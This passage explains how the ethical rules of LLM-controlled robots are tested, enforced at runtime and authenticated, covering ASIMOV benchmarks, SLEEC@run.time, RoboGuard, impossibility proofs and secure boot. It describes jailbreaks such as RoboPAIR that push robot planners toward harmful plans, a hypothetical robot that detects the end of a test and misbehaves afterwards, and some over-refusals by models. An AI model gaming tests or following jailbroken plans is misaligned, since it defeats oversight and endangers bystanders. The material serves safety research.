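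### A bad rule, or a good rule that the model does not follow

A wrong answer on the benchmark can mean that the constitution fails to forbid something harmful, or that it forbids it and the model misses the violation. The alignment score does not distinguish these errors, although they need different fixes. Better wording will not help much if the model disregards it, and training a model to obey a bad rule more strictly makes the robot behave worse.

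When a model allows a harm, one way to tell whether the rule or the model is at fault is to ask several people to apply the written rule to the case. The rule is at fault if they agree that it permits the harm, and the model is at fault if they agree that the rule forbids it. If they cannot agree on what the rule requires, it is too vague to test the model with.

In a live demonstration by Sermanet and colleagues, a model on a video call judged instructions to use a knife on whatever lay on a chopping board. It allowed the user to cut a banana but not a hand, citing a rule against harming living things. On another occasion, it refused to allow a banana to be cut because it classed the banana as a fragile item. This was a mistake, since few people would read a rule about fragile items that way. The model also refused to allow an egg to be cut, because it considered the egg a living thing.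 Sermanet and colleagues do not count that as a failure, because people disagree about using animals for food. If the robot's owner wants it to prepare eggs, somebody has to amend the rule.

The model's explanations made these cases easy to sort, though the reason a model gives is not always what led to its answer.

Scores also depend on the combination of rules and model. On the injury questions, adding Asimov's laws lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's score from 89.7% to 87.6% but raised GPT-4 Turbo's from 90.6% to 92.0%. A manufacturer that replaces a robot's model therefore has to repeat the tests, even if the constitution is unchanged. A valid digital signature on the new model's weights would show where they came from, but not how the model will apply the rules.

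### Models that break rules they have been given

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing obedience alone. Its benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0, has three parts: 319 written scenarios based on injury reports, 287 short generated videos of accidents, and 164 generated pictures, each with a physical limit that the robot must respect.

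In the third part, the prompt might state that each of the robot's arms can carry 10 kilograms, that the robot must use both arms for objects between 10 and 20 kilograms, and that it cannot lift anything heavier. The user asks the model to point to the items the robot can safely handle. People have already drawn boxes around the objects that break the limit, and the model fails if it points inside any of them.

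Such a rule is sound and precise, yet the leading models of September 2025 failed in 38.6% to 75% of cases. They did worst on limits on the shape and type of the robot's gripper. Some of these failures may be errors of perception. A model that points to a 25-kilogram box may have ignored the weight limit, or it may have estimated from the picture that the box weighs 15 kilograms. Asking it to estimate the weight before it points would help distinguish the two.

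The same models did much better with text alone. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the likely injury in written scenarios 92.3% of the time on average. The best scores were lower for judging how an action would change the risk (74%) and how severe an injury would be afterwards (66%). The models were worse at recognising risks in video than in text, by 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% for GPT-5. In 56% of the videos, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified to within half a second the last moment when a robot could have prevented the accident. Smaller models, which are fast enough to run on a robot, generally did worse. All the models improved when they had more time to reason.

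Newer models follow such rules far better. In April 2026, Graesser and Xu reported that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 was Google DeepMind's safest robotics model yet, and that the company's robotics models perceived injury risks more accurately than the general model Gemini 3.0 Flash, by 6% in text and 10% in video. In July, Hansen and Xu gave the title of safest model to ER 2. The company published its main safety scores as a chart, and Utomo (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2*, a blog post for a company that sells AI customer-service agents, lists the values:

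| Model | Following safety instructions | Detecting people within a metre |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 47.2% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 83.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.9% | 77.1% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | 97.9% | 93.0% |

The company had called the April model its "safest" even though the model followed fewer than half of these instructions, so the label is weak evidence of how safe a model is. The figures also depend on how a model has to answer. In the April tests, both Gemini models were very accurate when they answered in text, but ER 1.6 did better at pointing to objects and Gemini 3.0 Flash did better at drawing boxes round them. The tests may have changed between releases, so the 2025 failure rates and the 2026 scores do not form a single trend.

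Google DeepMind has also introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, a benchmark that is closer to a robot's actual work. According to Parada, it tests whether a reasoning model refuses unsafe calls to its tools, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks for human help when it is unsure. *LEASH* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Argon, one of the newest models, reasons well about space when planning a robot's actions but sometimes fails to follow its written policy.

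### Harms that a list of accidents leaves out

Injury reports do not reliably reveal discrimination. A robot that keeps further away from people of one religion causes no injury that a hospital would record, and each of its choices may look acceptable on its own. To find the fault, a tester has to keep the task the same and change only the description of the person.

*LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024) tests language models for direct discrimination in robot tasks such as choosing a facial expression or how close to stand to someone, rescuing people and helping at home. It uses established methods for connecting language models to robots. Separate tasks assess safety in context, because language models can produce violent, dangerous and illegal content, including incitement to theft and harassment. The paper cites earlier work in which a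 robotics algorithm identified pictures of Black people as "human" less often than pictures of people of other races. It argues for routine, systematic risk assessments because companies and researchers have already shown robots controlled by language models to the public in live demonstrations.

A constitution could fail to prevent unequal treatment because it contains no rule against it, or because the model breaks the rule without any single answer looking wrong. The usual method compares one answer at a time with a human label, so it would miss the second fault.

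### Using disagreement between models to find gaps

AI companies publish long documents, often called model specs, that describe how their models should behave. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) presents a way to find faults in these documents without anyone having to imagine each fault first. The researchers generated more than 300,000 scenarios that force a choice between two values and compared the answers of twelve leading language models.

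If a set of principles clearly settles a case, models that follow it should give similar answers. If their answers differ widely, the principles may contradict each other or be too vague or general to decide between the answers. Under the constitution that requires both consent before any action and immediate help in an emergency, one model might call for help for the unconscious person in the smoke-filled room, while another might wait for permission. Their disagreement would lead a reviewer to the two conflicting rules.

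The researchers found all three kinds of fault in current specs. Models broke their specs 5 to 13 times as often in scenarios with high disagreement as in others. Developers can therefore send the most disputed cases to human reviewers first, which helps when there are 300,000 cases.

Disagreement between models does not prove that a rule is bad. Models from different companies have different specs and training, and the study found that each family of models had its own priorities. Models will also disagree if a rule is clear but one of them breaks it, so a reviewer still has to read each case and decide whether the rule or the model is at fault. Agreement is even weaker evidence that a rule is good, because models that learned from much the same text can share a mistake. The study also tested conversations, not robots, so it could not reveal a rule that models interpret the same way in text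 but differently when they rely on camera images.

### What a score says about rare situations

A model can pass every case in a small test and still have a dangerous failure rate. If a model fails a proportion p of cases, its chance of passing n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. That chance drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. A model that passed all 164 of the picture tests in ASIMOV-2.0 could therefore fail nearly 2% of such cases. To show with 95% confidence that it fails fewer than one in 100,000, it would need to pass about 300,000 tests without a failure.

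Small failure rates also add up. A household robot that faced one situation a day like those in the safety-instruction test, and got 97.9% of them right, would get about eight a year wrong. Whether anyone was hurt would depend on other safeguards, such as collision avoidance or a guardrail that checks each plan during operation.

These calculations depend on the test cases being a fair sample of what the robot will meet. The cases in ASIMOV-2.0 are not, because Jindal and colleagues deliberately chose unusual accidents and balanced the types of injury so that common ones would not dominate. This makes the benchmark better at finding weaknesses, but its scores cannot predict accidents per year. The injury reports also describe accidents in people's everyday lives, and a robot may cause injuries that no hospital has yet recorded.

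Another reason hard cases are missing is that the researchers removed written scenarios and videos when the five people labelling each one disagreed too much. The remaining questions have clear answers, but a robot cannot discard a situation because people would disagree about it, and its rules may matter most in those situations.

Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC*, add that a test of the model alone leaves out faulty sensors, imprecise motors and the small errors that build up over a long shift. They use this to argue for independent certification of whole robots, under a scheme that their own company is developing. They also stretch the evidence in their example of a care-home resident who asks a robot for her insulin, when the robot has no authority to give medicine and should call a nurse. They say ASIMOV demonstrates that leading models fail at this more than 30% of the time, but that figure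 comes from the 2025 tests of physical limits. How well a model judges the weight of a box doesn't show whether it would handle the request for insulin correctly.

Google DeepMind does not treat its scores as enough for such settings either. Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 stopped a humanoid robot when a person came near and resumed work only once the area was clear. But the company warns in its undated page *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* that its models' ability to stop for people "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system". In its model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), it tells users not to use the model for safety-critical work, including in healthcare and transport. This would rule out using the model in a robot that reminds patients to take their medicine.

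## Checking the rules against circumstances while the robot runs

A robot can pass every test before deployment and still meet conditions its makers never considered. In *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues (2016) explain that engineers can prove software behaves well as long as its surroundings meet certain assumptions, but cannot confirm those assumptions until they know where the software will run. Sokolsky and colleagues therefore keep the proof and add a monitor that tests the assumptions during operation.

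### How an approval can lapse

Engineers call the conditions in which a system is meant to work its operational design domain. For a self-driving car, these might include certain types of road, weather and times of day. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, point out that safety claims hold only under those conditions, and that conditions change after approval. The fog may be thicker than the designers allowed for, a camera mounting may work loose, or an operator may rely at night on a vision model trained only on daytime pictures.

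An ethical rule can lapse in the same way. *A Process to Enforce Ethical Requirements of Autonomous Systems at Runtime* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) discusses a SLEEC rule for a firefighting drone. When an operator starts its camera, the drone sounds an alarm. If a person is nearby, it flies home instead, because the loud alarm would be antisocial. But if the temperature is also above 35°C, the rule requires nothing, because its designers treat that temperature as evidence of a fire. Somebody could reasonably approve this rule in Norway, but on a hot afternoon in southern Spain, the weather alone would cancel the drone's duty to fly home.

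A new user can have the same effect as a new place, as when a hospital moves a reminder robot to a dementia ward. A change in the law is harder to notice because no sensor detects it. The care robot for patients with diabetes shares a patient's data with authorised people if she has consented. If a new law required her to renew her consent every month, the robot would start breaking the law, and somebody would have to rewrite the rule and send the robot the new version.

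### Following a rule through an exercise session

SLEEC@run.time, the software that De Sanctis and colleagues built for this care robot, works alongside the robot's ordinary control program. It runs in a loop:

1. Monitor the conditions. One component turns sensor data into the conditions that the rules mention. For example, it counts a room as too warm at 26°C or above.
2. Find the active rule and clause. When a condition changes, a component called the enforcer runs an executable model of the rules. Some rules apply only at certain times, such as during training or meals.
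3. Issue an obligation. The model's output is a duty such as "alert the nurse", sometimes with a delay or a deadline.
4. Carry it out. Another component translates the duty into tasks for the robot, which take priority over whatever the robot had planned. The robot may first have to reach a point where it can safely change what it is doing.

The model that engineers can analyse for errors before use is the same one that runs during operation, unlike the rewritten consequence engine in the 2015 proof.

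Suppose a patient is meant to do ten squats but stops after six. The rule for exercise sessions has a default instruction and three "unless" clauses, and the enforcer goes through them in order.

| What the monitor reports during training | What the robot must do |
|---|---|
| She has stopped, and she did all ten squats | Show the next exercise after one minute |
| She has stopped early | Encourage her to finish |
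| She has stopped early, and the robot has already encouraged her | Ask on its screen how she is and what she would like to do |
| All of the above, and the exercise has caused a physical problem | Tell her that the session is suspended, and alert the nurse |

At six squats, the first "unless" condition holds and the second does not, so the robot encourages her. If she still doesn't continue, the second condition also holds, and the robot asks whether she would like a longer rest or some water. If the monitor then reports a physical problem, the robot suspends the session.

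The enforcer stops at the first false condition, so it reproduces the gap the reviewers left for a patient who gets hurt on her last repetition.

### What the evaluation measured

The developers generated 750 test cases with random combinations of conditions and worked out from the rules what the robot should do in each. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* reports that the software issued the expected obligation every time. This is good evidence that the developers translated the rules correctly into the executable model, but no evidence that the rules are good, because the expected answers came from the same rules.

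The tests also did not involve perception, because a test program supplied the conditions directly, as if the robot had already recognised them. The program ran on a TurtleBot 4, a small wheeled robot that the developers chose partly to keep a real robot's sensors from interfering. Getting a care robot to recognise that a patient is in pain or in REM sleep is a separate and probably harder problem.

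The robot received its obligation an average of 76.1 milliseconds after a condition changed, and the slowest case took 104 milliseconds. Running the rules took only 1.68 milliseconds, and most of the rest was spent on preparing and passing messages. A delay of a tenth of a second hardly matters when a robot is deciding whether to encourage a patient, but a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 1.4 metres in that time.

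The enforcer ran on an external workstation that communicated with the robot over Wi-Fi. The developers used a robot with little computing power to represent a difficult case, but the workstation did most of the computing. A robot set up this way stops receiving obligations if the connection fails.

To see how the delay grows, the developers generated 110 artificial rule sets, each with 10 to 60 rules and 2 to 20 clauses per rule, and ran 50 tests on each. The time to run the rules grew roughly with the square of the total number of clauses, so twice as many clauses took about four times as long. Rule sets with up to about 300 clauses took less than 300 milliseconds. The care robot's nine rules have only 23 clauses. The largest published rule set in the comparison has 39 rules, and an artificial set of about that size took 15 milliseconds. The growth would matter for a robot with thousands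 of clauses, because 3,000 clauses would take about half a minute if the trend continued.

The developers also demonstrated the exercise rule on ARI, a humanoid robot, which showed a user an exercise and asked her how she wanted to proceed. This prototype did not yet support delays and deadlines, which some of the rules need. At mealtimes, for example, the robot must alert a nurse if it cannot wake a patient within five minutes.

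An administrator can upload a new set of rules while the enforcer is running, without changing the robot's other software. A hospital could therefore correct the data-sharing rule on the day a new law took effect. But an intruder who gained access to the upload path could replace all the robot's ethical rules at once, and the enforcer would impose the new ones.

### Turning general rules into constraints for one scene

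SLEEC rules refer only to conditions that their authors thought of. In *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) present RoboGuard, which starts from much more general rules. Their experiments used three: respect people's privacy, do not physically harm anyone, and avoid potentially hazardous areas. The robot gets its plans from a language model, and RoboGuard checks each plan before the robot carries it out.

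1. The robot builds a map of the places and objects around it. The map includes which places it can travel between and where it can reach each object from.
2. A second language model receives the map, the general rules and a list of the robot's possible actions. It reasons through the rules one at a time and writes constraints for the present scene. If somebody is standing in the corridor, for example, it might write that the robot must never go to that part of the corridor.
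3. An ordinary program, with no language model in it, compares the plan with the constraints. If the plan obeys them all, the robot may carry it out. Otherwise, RoboGuard substitutes behaviour that does.

Users cannot send text to the second language model, so a malicious request reaches the planner but not the guard. Ravichandran and colleagues call this model the "root-of-trust LLM" because every later step depends on its constraints.

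RoboGuard was tested in simulation with seven kinds of harmful request, such as blocking an emergency exit, knocking a shelf onto a bystander or secretly watching someone. Each request was phrased in ten ways and tried in three settings, for 210 trials per attack. The strongest attack used RoboPAIR, a program that searches for wording that gets past a model's safety training.

| Attack | Unsafe plans without RoboGuard | Unsafe plans with RoboGuard |
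|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Request inside a misleading template | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| RoboPAIR | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| RoboPAIR with access to the guard's internal state | not measured | 5.2% |

The robot still completed all the safe tasks in the test, so the guard did not achieve these figures by refusing everything. But there were only ten safe tasks, and they were simple, such as finding an object or inspecting a harmless area.

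Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the third step always produces a plan that obeys the constraints. The failures therefore came from the second step, when the language model wrote the wrong constraints or left one out. In some trials, for instance, the guard had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool. In one set of office scenes, attacks succeeded 4.3% of the time. This rose to 12.8% when the model wrote its constraints without reasoning step by step, and to 25.7% when the researchers also made its output more random. The model was GPT-4o, and a current one would probably miss fewer constraints.

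The researchers then tried 35 harmful requests on a real wheeled robot. With RoboPAIR's wording, all 35 succeeded without the guard and none succeeded with it. A guard that blocks 35 requests in a row could still fail about 8% of the time, so the real robot was not necessarily safer than the simulated one.

In one of these trials, the attacker told the robot to find a person and collide with her. Nobody was on the map at first, so RoboGuard wrote no constraint and let the robot explore. When the robot detected someone and added her to the map, RoboGuard wrote a constraint that kept the robot away from her. A check against present circumstances should work this way, but it only works if the map is right. If the robot fails to see the person, or an intruder deletes her from the map, RoboGuard never writes the constraint. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that a badly corrupted map would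 make RoboGuard fail.

RoboGuard's constraints also take effect without anyone reviewing them, because its model writes them on the spot. With SLEEC@run.time, experts can read the care robot's nine rules and argue about them before any patient meets the robot.

### Noticing that the robot has left its approved conditions

SLEEC@run.time would apply the drone's 35-degree clause in southern Spain just as it would in Norway. To avoid this, a robot needs a separate check that its rules were meant for the situation it is in.

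The most direct method is to write down the assumptions and test them continually. *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications* (2024) describes a program that converts the assumptions in a robot's task specification into a monitor. The monitor checks what the robot did, and what it sensed before and after, against these assumptions and lists every one that was violated. For example, if the specification assumes that doors stay open unless the robot closes them, the monitor would report a door that somebody else had shut.

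Such a monitor could also support the proofs about ethical layers, for example by watching for the circular preferences that Bremner and colleagues had to rule out in one of their proofs. The survey *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018) mentions similar earlier work in which a monitor detects unexpected interactions with the surroundings, showing that a previous proof no longer applies.

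It is harder to write down assumptions for a trained neural network. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, observe that developers often use such networks precisely because they cannot fully specify the conditions. Their own example is a network that finds the runway in pictures from a landing aircraft. They distinguish three types of monitor:

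| Monitor | What it checks | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | Whether measurable conditions, such as position and weather, are within the approved limits | Mistakes that the network makes within those limits |
| Unfamiliar inputs | Whether an image differs markedly from the training data | Mistakes on images that look familiar |
| Model failure | Whether the network's internal activity or its output suggests a mistake | Dangers in the wider system that leave no sign in the network |

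A monitor for unfamiliar inputs can also raise false alarms, since a network sometimes copes well with images unlike any in its training data.

Hodge and colleagues use an example to show why one monitor may not be enough. A car built for the European market has a network that recognises traffic signs. If the car meets a Chinese sign, it has left its approved conditions, and a location check would reveal this. The check would find nothing wrong if the car met a rare European sign, which is within the approved conditions but may have hardly appeared in the training data. It would also find nothing wrong if the network had failed to learn a sign that the training data did include.

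Even all three monitors would leave a gap for a robot with ethical rules, because they are designed to catch errors of perception. If somebody moves a care robot from a rehabilitation centre to a family home, its camera images may still look familiar, and it may correctly recognise the beds, doors and people in them. But the designers wrote its rules about privacy and when to wake someone for patients under a nurse's care, and the home may have no nurse to alert. They would have to list "a nurse is on duty" as an assumption and give the robot some way to check it, such as a message from the staff rota.

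A robot that leaves its approved conditions unnoticed may seem to work normally for a while. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) describes an automated vehicle that can still drive outside its approved conditions but can no longer carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre, such as stopping safely at the roadside. If something then fails, the vehicle's ability to stop safely may depend on luck. A vehicle near the edge of its approved conditions could also move in and out of them many times without detecting the change. For this reason, some monitors react early. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) describes research on monitors that detect an approaching limit and reduce what the vehicle does before its normal driving becomes unsafe.

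### Why no checker can judge every robot

*Impossibility Results for the Online Verification of Ethical and Legal Behaviour* (van Leeuwen and Wiedermann, 2021) proves that no monitor can determine, for every robot, whether it will always obey its ethical rules, even if the monitor can read the robot's program and watch the robot at work.

Their result resembles Rice's theorem, a classic result about ordinary computer programs. It concerns properties of what a program does, as opposed to how somebody wrote it. According to the theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has such a property, unless all programs have it or none do. "Always behaves ethically" is a property that some robots have and others lack. Rice's theorem doesn't apply to robots directly, because a robot's program keeps reacting to its surroundings instead of computing a result and stopping. Van Leeuwen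 and Wiedermann therefore needed a separate proof, which goes roughly as follows:

1. Take a robot program that always behaves ethically, and a modified version that sometimes does not.
2. Choose any ordinary computer program and call it Q.
3. Build a robot that behaves ethically while it runs Q in the background, 100 steps at a time. If Q ever finishes, the robot switches to the modified version.
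4. This robot always behaves ethically only if Q never finishes. A checker that could judge every robot could therefore also tell, for every Q, whether Q ever finishes.

No algorithm can do that for all programs. Computer scientists call this the halting problem.

The proof assumes that the robot's memory is unlimited, since Q may need more and more of it. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann accept that this assumption is too strong for real robots. In *Validating Non-trivial Semantic Properties of Autonomous Robots* (2022), they note that an algorithm can settle the question when finite-state machines describe both the robot's behaviour and the property. A robot with limited memory has a finite number of states, so a model checker could in principle examine them all. In practice, even one gigabyte of memory has far more possible states than any computer could list.

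The 2021 paper has a second proof that does not need unlimited memory. It is about a checker that judges a single message between two robots:

1. Suppose a checker can look at any two robots and always say correctly whether the message that one is about to send the other is ethical.
2. Choose a situation in which one possible message is ethical and another is not. Perhaps the second robot must turn left or right, and telling it to turn right would be unethical.
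3. Build a contrary robot. Before it sends its message, it asks the checker whether a robot with the recipient's program would send an ethical message here. If the answer is yes, it sends "turn right". If the answer is no, it sends "turn left".
4. Let the contrary robot meet another robot with the same program. The question it puts to the checker is now about its own message. It does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so the checker is wrong whichever answer it gives.

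This proof does not depend on the halting problem, and it applies even to a checker that isn't an algorithm. But it assumes that the contrary robot can read the other robot's program and run or consult the checker. It also assumes that the checker always answers yes or no, and never answers "I don't know" or judges the two messages equally good. If the robots have limited memory, the proof rules out only checkers small enough for a robot to use, not a larger checker that the robot cannot consult.

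The 2022 paper extends the argument to a tester who may read the robot's program, choose its inputs and watch it throughout the test. The tester must then give a verdict that does not depend on which test was chosen. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen build a robot that detects the end of the test and misbehaves later only if it has passed. Either verdict is therefore wrong, because the robot misbehaves after passing and always behaves well after failing. Volkswagen's emissions software exploited a similar weakness by detecting official tests and letting the engine pollute more on the road.

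### What engineers can still check

These results rule out a single checker that works for all robots, including those designed to defeat it. They do not prevent engineers from verifying particular robots, and a hospital only needs to check its own.

Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann suggest limiting which programs robots may run. A ban on open-ended background computation would exclude the robot that runs Q, and a ban on consulting the checker would exclude the contrary robot. The decision module that Bremner and colleagues verified is limited in this way. The 2022 paper recommends "correctness-by-construction", which means designing a system to have the required property from the start instead of inspecting a finished program for it. But a limited program can do less, and large neural networks do not fit easily within such limits.

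The 2021 paper also suggests that ethical laws should leave no room for differing opinions, for example by always putting a car's passengers first. This would make the right action easier to identify, but the proof still seems to apply. A robot could disobey even a clear law, so there would still be one message that complies and one that does not.

Engineers can also ask whether a robot could break a rule within a limited period, such as the next ten seconds or the length of its present plan, instead of whether it will ever break one. A checker can then follow the program for a fixed number of steps, and whether Q would eventually finish no longer matters. RoboGuard's final check works this way because the plans it examines have an end. However, the harm may come after the period checked, as it did with the simulated robot that looked only one action ahead. A time limit also doesn't solve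 the problem of the contrary robot, because a single message is enough to prove the checker wrong.

Blocking doubtful actions does defeat the contrary robot. A guard placed between the robot's planner and its transmitter does not have to predict what the robot will say, because it checks each message after the robot has composed it. By then the robot can no longer change the message. The guard can also block any message it cannot classify, whereas the proof requires a yes or no answer. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen write that their results rule out "ethical governors" that keep robots from acting unethically during operation, but the proofs rule out only a governor that can certify any robot's future conduct, not one that vets each proposed action.

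The same approach works for a neural network that nobody can fully verify. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) analyses the system without the network to work out which sequences of network outputs could lead to a violation. A monitor then checks the network's outputs against this analysis while the system runs. The engineers get a guarantee about the whole system without predicting what the network will do, provided their model of the rest of the system is accurate.

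A guard still has to judge each action correctly, which can be difficult even for one decision. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann cite a scenario by Englert and colleagues in which the right choice depends on whether another agent's program will ever finish, so no algorithm can always find it. The scenario is contrived, but ordinary uncertainty also makes actions hard to judge, and a cautious guard will sometimes stop a robot from doing something harmless and useful.

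Refusing an action is also safe only if the robot has a harmless alternative. The e-puck robot saved the "human" by getting in its way, which a guard against collisions would have blocked. A guard that can only block actions cannot make the robot call the fire brigade when a smoke alarm sounds. SLEEC@run.time could make it call, because it issues obligations as well as prohibitions, but only if somebody had written that rule.

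## Authenticating the software and the rules before the robot acts

An administrator can use SLEEC@run.time to replace a care robot's rules while the robot is working, so the robot needs a way to distinguish the hospital's new rules from an intruder's. In 2016, Winfield suggested that a robot could make a secure call to an "ethics authentication server". The server would return a cryptographic "ethics ticket", which the robot would use to enable its ethics functions.

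Winfield described the idea in two sentences of a blog post and left most of the details open. The server might check only that the robot is a genuine product of its manufacturer, in which case the aggressive robot from the shell game would get a ticket. To check the software, the server would need a trustworthy report of what the robot is running, and an altered robot could send a false one. The proposal also doesn't specify how long a ticket lasts or what a robot does without one. If a robot without a ticket kept running with its ethics functions off, an intruder could disable them by cutting the robot's network connection.

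In *Ethical Regulators and Super-Ethical Systems*, Ashby proposes tying a robot's capabilities to its rules. An official authority would sign modules of rules for its jurisdiction, such as gun law or traffic rules. An armed robot that drove across a border without the new country's modules would no longer be able to use its gun or drive. A monitor that found an invalid module could put the robot into a fail-safe mode, preserve the evidence and notify the manufacturer or the authorities. Corrections would reach every robot directly, including those whose manufacturer had gone out of business.

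Ashby does not explain how the robot would know which country it is in. If it relied on satellite positioning, someone could fake the signal and make it load the wrong country's rules, which would still have a valid signature. Signed rules also don't protect the software that interprets them, so an intruder could add a minus sign to a scoring program without changing any official module. And if an ordinary program disables the gun, an intruder can alter that program too. Either scheme therefore needs to check the robot's software from the moment it starts.

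### Hashes and signatures

The basic tool for authenticating software is the hash, a fixed-length number that a hash function computes from a file of any length. The common function SHA-256 produces a 256-bit hash. Changing a single character of the file changes about half of the hash's bits, so the hashes of the helpful and aggressive versions of the shell-game program would look unrelated, even though the programs differ by only one minus sign. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

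A hash stored beside the program is little protection, because an intruder who can replace the program can replace the hash as well. A digital signature solves this by tying the hash to a secret that the intruder does not have. In the RSA system, the manufacturer chooses two secret prime numbers, p and q, and publishes their product N along with another number, e. It then computes a private number d, such that e × d leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (p − 1)(q − 1). Signing and checking work as follows:

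signature = hash^d mod N

hash = signature^e mod N

Here "mod N" means the remainder after division by N. As a toy example, take p = 5 and q = 11, so that N = 55, and let e = 3 and d = 27. If the file's hash is 2, its signature is 2^27 mod 55 = 18. The robot needs only the public numbers, N and e, to check the signature. It computes 18^3 mod 55 = 5,832 mod 55 = 2 and compares the result with the hash of the file it has received.

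The N in a real key has hundreds of digits, which makes it much harder to factor than 55 (5 × 11). *What AI Cannot Solve* (2026) explains that someone who could split N into its two primes could compute d and sign files as the manufacturer. Real systems also add padding, a fixed kind of formatting, to the hash before signing it.

### Following the minus sign from power-on

A signature is useful only if something trustworthy checks it. *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (D'Onghia and Lioy, 2026) describes secure boot and measured boot, two ways of building a chain of checks while a computer starts.

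Secure boot begins with a small piece of code that nobody can change, usually because it is in read-only memory. This code checks the manufacturer's signature on the next program, typically a bootloader, before running it. The bootloader then checks the operating system in the same way. If any check fails, the computer does not finish starting up.

Measured boot keeps a record and stops nothing. Each program computes the hash of the next one before starting it and sends the hash to a protected store, usually a security chip called a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). The chip has registers that software cannot simply overwrite. Software can only update them by this formula:

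new register = H(old register ‖ hash of component)

H is the hash function, and ‖ appends the second string to the first. The register typically starts at zero when the computer powers up.

Suppose the shell-game robot had such a chip and measured five components in order. The letters in this table stand for the long numbers in the register.

| Component just measured | Register with the original software | Register after someone adds the minus sign |
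|---|---|---|
| Bootloader | A | A |
| Operating system | B | B |
| Simulator | C | C |
| Scoring program | D | X |
| Settings file | E | Y |

The last value differs even though nobody has touched the settings file, because each new value depends on the one before. The intruder cannot repair the register by loading the original scoring program afterwards, since that would only add another entry. To get from X back to D, the intruder would have to find an input for which H gives D, and nobody knows a practical way to do that either.

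The chain can stop the aggressive program only if it extends to applications. If it ends once the operating system has loaded, the robot passes every check and then runs the altered scoring program, which starts later. An operating system that also checks signatures on applications will find that the scoring program no longer matches its signature and refuse to run it, which is the earliest the chain can catch the minus sign.

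If the operating system measures applications without blocking them, the aggressive program runs, and the only trace is the changed register. The program can't remove this trace, because the operating system hashed the program before running it. On Linux, a component called the Integrity Measurement Architecture can extend measurement to applications and other files, but engineers must specify which ones. A policy that covered only compiled programs might miss an ethical layer written in Python, as several of the laboratory robots' layers were.

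### How a robot proves its software to a server

Somebody still has to read the register and compare it with the right value. An altered robot can't be trusted to do this because it could report that all is well, so in remote attestation another computer makes the comparison. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines the roles involved. It was published by the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's standards, but it is informational and doesn't lay down a protocol. The table applies its main roles to a robot that fetches medicine in a hospital.

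| Role | Task | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about its own software | The robot |
| Verifier | Judges the evidence | A hospital server |
| Relying party | Uses the verifier's result to decide what to allow | A locked medicine cabinet |
| Endorser | Vouches for the hardware that produces the evidence | The maker of the robot's TPM |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the hashes of approved software | The robot's manufacturer |

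One exchange might go like this:

1. The robot asks the cabinet to open for the morning round. The cabinet asks for a recent result from the hospital server.
2. The robot contacts the server, which sends it a fresh random number, called a nonce. Suppose it is 58213, though real ones are much longer.
3. The robot's TPM signs a statement containing the register and 58213, using a key that stays inside the chip. The robot sends this statement, called a quote, together with a log of the hash of every component it has loaded.
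4. The server checks the signature and confirms that the number is 58213. It recomputes the register from the log and checks that it matches the one in the quote. Then it compares each hash in the log with the manufacturer's list.
5. If everything matches, the server signs a result that names the robot and expires after one minute.
6. The robot presents the result to the cabinet, which checks the server's signature and opens.

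If someone has added the minus sign, the log contains a hash that is not on the manufacturer's list. The intruder could edit the log to show the approved hash, but then the register value recomputed from the log would not match the one in the quote. Replaying yesterday's quote, from before the change, would also fail because it contains yesterday's random number.

The signed result serves the purpose Winfield intended for an ethics ticket. Birkholz and colleagues call this the passport model, because the robot carries the result and can show it to several relying parties, as a traveller shows a passport. In their background-check model, the robot would instead give its evidence to the cabinet, which would forward it to the server. In both models the robot has no access by default, so cutting the network connection no longer leaves it working without ethics but stops it from fetching medicine,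 which may also be harmful if a patient is waiting for her insulin.

The exchange works only if something outside the robot's main computer acts on the result. Nikou, Kekatos and colleagues (2026), in *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action*, point out that a computer under an intruder's control can ignore the result of a check on itself. A robot that uses a ticket to enable its own ethics functions has this weakness. It is safer for the cabinet, a door lock or a separate motor controller to require the ticket.

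That still wouldn't stop a robot from doing harm by standing still, as the aggressive one did in the shell game. Birkholz and colleagues describe a timer in a protected chip that could help by forcing a restart unless it regularly receives fresh proof of the system's health. A restart could bring back the approved program if the robot still had a clean copy. But restarting could be dangerous if the robot was lifting a patient.

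### What to measure

An intruder who cannot alter the scoring program can do much the same harm by changing something it relies on. The robots in earlier experiments suggest what else the measurement should include.

| Item | Example of a harmful change |
|---|---|
| Rules | Raising the reminder robot's threshold until it accepts every refusal |
| Priorities | Ranking robots above humans in a consequence engine |
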